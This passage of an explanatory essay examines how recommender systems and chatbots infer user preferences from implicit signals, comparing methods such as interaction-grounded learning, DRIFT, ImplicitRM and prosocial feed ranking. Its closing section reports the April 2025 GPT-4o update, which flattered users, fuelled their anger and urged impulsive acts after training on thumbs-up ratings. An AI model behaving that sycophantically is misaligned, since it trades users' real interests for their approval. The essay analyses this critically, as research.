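They had good reason to change it, since people pressed the button more often after opening a notification. But they also judged their models by whether every behaviour except opting out of notifications counted as evidence of value. Lingering can pass that test only if its sign is positive, so the 99 percent is not independent evidence that people like what they linger over.

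The method needs other assumptions too. To estimate how often people open notifications they value, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They also assumed that people who open a tweet and dislike it are equally likely to press the button whether they glance at it or stare. If people who stare at something upsetting are less likely to press the button, the model will wrongly count some of their staring as liking.

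Milli and colleagues considered the "favourite" button as a positive anchor, but people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

### Learning what a reaction means

*Interaction-grounded learning* tries to do without labels. In the setting that *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) introduced, a program sees a situation, chooses an action and observes a reaction, but never sees the reward. It has to learn a policy $\pi$, which chooses the actions, and a decoder $\psi$, which turns each reaction into a score between 0 and 1. As Xie and colleagues explain, the original method learns both at once by maximising

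$$V(\pi, \psi) - V(\pi_{\text{base}}, \psi).$$

Here $V$ is the average decoded score, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a policy that the developers know does badly, such as choosing at random. Knowing this fixes the sign, as it did in the number-guessing example, because the difference is largest when the decoder gives high scores to reactions that a good policy can produce often and a random one cannot.

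That works when the only possibilities are success and failure. It can fail badly with a feed, because random videos seldom delight or appal people. Suppose random videos get a smile 5 percent of the time, a grimace 5 percent of the time and no reaction otherwise. If the decoder rewards smiles, a policy that gets smiles 80 percent of the time beats random choice by 75 percentage points, but a policy that gets grimaces 80 percent of the time has the same lead if the decoder rewards grimaces.

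In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) found this failure in data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Their version with two user states, satisfied and not satisfied, drew about 34 percent more dislikes than the service's existing system. They therefore used three states: satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied.

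Their method first identifies the strong reactions by trying to guess from each reaction which item the user saw. They assume that users are indifferent more than half the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{item} \mid \text{indifferent}) = \frac{P(\text{indifferent} \mid \text{item})\,P(\text{item})}{P(\text{indifferent})} \le 2\,P(\text{item}),$$

because the first factor on top is at most 1 and the bottom is more than a half. So if a reaction makes an item more than twice as likely as it was before, the user was not indifferent. For example, suppose a service shows ten videos equally often, and a certain reaction makes it 60 percent likely that the user has just seen the one about spiders. Since 60 percent is more than twice 10 percent, the method counts this as a strong reaction. The user may have loved the video or hated it.

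To find the sign, the developers have to supply a "definitely negative" signal, which satisfied users never give and dissatisfied users sometimes do. A dislike button might serve. A strong reaction without this signal scores $+1$, and one with it scores $-1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the developers' estimate of how often dissatisfied users give the signal. If the estimate is 10 percent, each signal scores −10. When the estimate is right, the average score for something people dislike is

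$$0.1 \times (-10) + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1,$$

which is just below the zero for something they ignore. But if dissatisfied users really give the signal only 5 percent of the time, the average is $+0.45$, and the system will prefer things people dislike to things they ignore. The method therefore depends on the same number that was missing in the hide-button example, the rate at which unhappy people speak up, and a random survey could help supply it.

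With three states, the number of dislikes on the image service no longer differed significantly from the existing system's, though the estimate ranged from 25 percent fewer to 27 percent more. In a separate comparison, the three-state method drew significantly fewer dislikes than a system that maximised clicks.

Maghakian and colleagues also simulated news recommendations on Facebook, using the angry emoji as their definitely negative signal. That choice is doubtful, because people also use the emoji on news they are glad to have read. The simulation could not test this, because the researchers used the posts' reaction counts to help decide which posts readers had enjoyed.

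This method allows different people to react in different ways, and *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later proved performance guarantees for that setting. But Maghakian's team assumes that each person shows satisfaction in the same way whatever they are looking at. That assumption would fail for someone who smiles at a good joke and frowns in concentration at a good essay.

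### Whether people come back

People might stay for things that tempt them but come back for things they value. If so, a developer could measure whether people return the next day instead of how long each visit lasts. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal et al., 2024), cited in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), models when people use a service in an attempt to separate usefulness from engagement.

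*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) has a simple model of this kind. Each item has a utility $\beta$ for the user, whose enthusiasm for the service naturally decays at a rate $\alpha$. The user becomes more active if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$ and less active if it is smaller, so a change in activity shows which is larger. This is a sign of sorts, but it is the sign of $\beta - \alpha$ rather than of $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 2, an item with a utility of 1 is pleasant, but a feed full of such items will gradually lose its users.

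Returns are also rare, slow to arrive and hard to trace to any one recommendation. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, therefore looked for earlier actions that predict them. On Pinterest, where people browse and save images, they took people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. From one day's behaviour, they tried to predict who would use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 percent did. Given one person who did and one who did not, the model ranked the person who did higher 65 to 70 percent of the time.

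Clicking on a lot of Pins and browsing lightly across many topics were both associated with more future use before the researchers adjusted for how many Pins a person had seen, and with less after. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted more future use either way. A day with many clicks may therefore mean only that someone scrolled past a lot of Pins.

The researchers also found that the median gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and keen users probably both stay longer and return sooner.

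Randomised experiments on the site provide better evidence. When the ranking credited Pins that led to downloads and screenshots later in the session, the number of weekly active users rose by 0.1 percent. Another experiment penalised Pins that people opened and quickly left without doing anything else. When the cutoff was one second for everyone, less active users tended to use the site less. Halving the cutoff for those users fixed this, and total time on the site rose by 0.35 percent while people hid and reported fewer Pins. A very short look evidently does not mean the same thing for every user.

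The gains are small, though they may be worth a lot to a large company. It is less clear what they show about value to users, because Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone whether they were glad they came back.

People can return out of habit. El Malki and colleagues cite research suggesting that about one in four people worldwide show signs of problematic or addictive social media use, and these people presumably return often. In the month-long experiment with AI companions, people increasingly wanted more companionship from AI even as their enjoyment of the warmer versions fell. A return visit can also have a cause unrelated to what the person saw last time, such as a message from a friend. Pinterest used its new rewards to choose which notifications to send, and a notification can cause the visit that the company then counts as a success.

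Return visits may still be better evidence than dwell time, but a system trained on them will learn to strengthen habits as readily as it learns to please people, unless something else in the data distinguishes habit from liking.

### Complaints and copied answers

The *DRIFT* method trains on the complaints that chatbot users type when an answer is bad. Wang and colleagues began with 491 conversations in which a user was unhappy with one answer and happy with the revised one, and trained a model on those pairs. They then took thousands of other answers that users had complained about and marked them as rejected. For each, the model read the complaint and an instruction to improve, then wrote a new answer, which the researchers marked as chosen. They trained the model on the new pairs by DPO, had the improved model write new answers, and repeated the process.

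The sign is correct only if the new answer is better than the one the user complained about. This is often likely, but nobody checks it. It would be false if the user had complained about a justified refusal and the model then complied. Wang's team tested for some of the possible damage and found that the trained models were no more toxic and no easier to trick into harmful answers.

The method raised the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 48.7 to 51.7. WildBench is a set of difficult requests from real users. A rival method did the reverse, marking answers that had satisfied users as chosen and the model's own new answers as rejected. After two rounds, the score had fallen to 37.9. The researchers suspect that the fixed set of satisfying answers had become outdated. Some of the new answers may also have been better than the old ones, which would give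 those training pairs the wrong sign.

*DRIFT* also worked on data with no complaints in it. When the rejected answers came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, the 7-billion-parameter model's best score was 50.9. A model twice that size gained more from UltraFeedback than from the real complaints, 4.2 points compared with 3.3. So part of the benefit may come from comparing a model's fresh answers with weaker ones, whether or not a user objected to the weaker ones.

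Satisfied users are harder to find, because most of them say nothing. A different group, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and several universities, developed a method called ImplicitRM for interpreting this silence. For each answer it estimates the probability $p$ that the user likes it and the probability $t$ that the user would copy it if so. If the user does not copy the answer, the probability that they liked it is

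$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 60 percent. In small talk, $t$ might be 20 percent, and silence lowers the probability of liking only to 55 percent. If the user has asked for facts to put in a report, $t$ might be 90 percent, and silence lowers the probability of liking to 13 percent. The method uses these probabilities as labels to improve its estimates of $p$ and $t$, then recalculates the labels.

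Wang's team proves that this training is unbiased if the calculated probabilities are correct. The log cannot guarantee that they are, because it records only how often people copy an answer, which is $p \times t$. If people copy 12 percent of one kind of answer, they may like 60 percent and copy a fifth of those, or like 20 percent and copy three-fifths of those. Telling these cases apart requires something besides the log, such as a survey or an assumption about how the two probabilities vary.

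The method did well in simulations based on three collections of rated answers. The researchers hid most of the ratings, leaving only simulated records of users copying some of the good answers. On UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad explained 15 percent of the variation in the true ratings, and ImplicitRM explained 52 percent. On HelpSteer the figures were 12 and 31 percent.

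But in these simulations nobody copied an answer they disliked. The paper acknowledges that real feedback can include mistakes such as misclicks, and leaves the problem to future work. If the signal were long looks instead of copies, ImplicitRM would treat every long look, even one at a car crash, as certain proof of liking.

### Changing what feeds reward

Some researchers have tried building feeds from what people say they want instead of from engagement. In the Twitter audit, re-sorting tweets this way reduced anger, but nobody used the re-sorted feed. El Malki and colleagues let 15 users of the social network Bluesky describe the feed they wanted in ordinary language. A language model turned each description into a list of sources and rules, which the user could edit. Over several weeks, participants found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and felt more in control.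 They also found that building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others struggled with.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to see either the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two of them favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also demoted toxic posts. The other three added reliable news, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans.

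On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So replacing a platform's ranking does not always reduce use, although these figures cover only desktop computers.

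People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the difference. Stray's team suggests that bad news and unwelcome ideas may be unpleasant, or that these rankings removed posts people valued. The team detected no effect on well-being. Of the ten main outcomes they measured, three showed significant effects, all of them small.

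The experiment is good evidence that a feed can reduce political hostility a little without driving people away. It did not test whether a feed can recover the sign of users' reactions, because the researchers decided which kinds of post were good for society and software identified those posts from their content. A post could rank highly whether or not the person seeing it would like it, and the lower experience scores suggest that some people did not like what they saw.

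### The flattering chatbot

Even an explicit, signed signal can lead a system away from what people endorse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model went too far in pleasing users: it flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

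The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But the company also said the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. These accounts do not compare the model with one trained without the ratings, so they cannot show how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

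A thumbs-up separates liking from aversion much better than dwell time does. Someone who gives one to a flattering answer has probably enjoyed it, so the rating may accurately show liking. But the same person might not want a chatbot that encourages them to quit their job while angry. Meta's researchers had a similar problem with the heart emoji, which users rarely gave to justified refusals.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release, but OpenAI launched it after users in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, rated it favourably. Users might also have favoured the update in a survey asking whether they liked each answer. Asking them a week later whether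 the advice had been good could have produced a different result.
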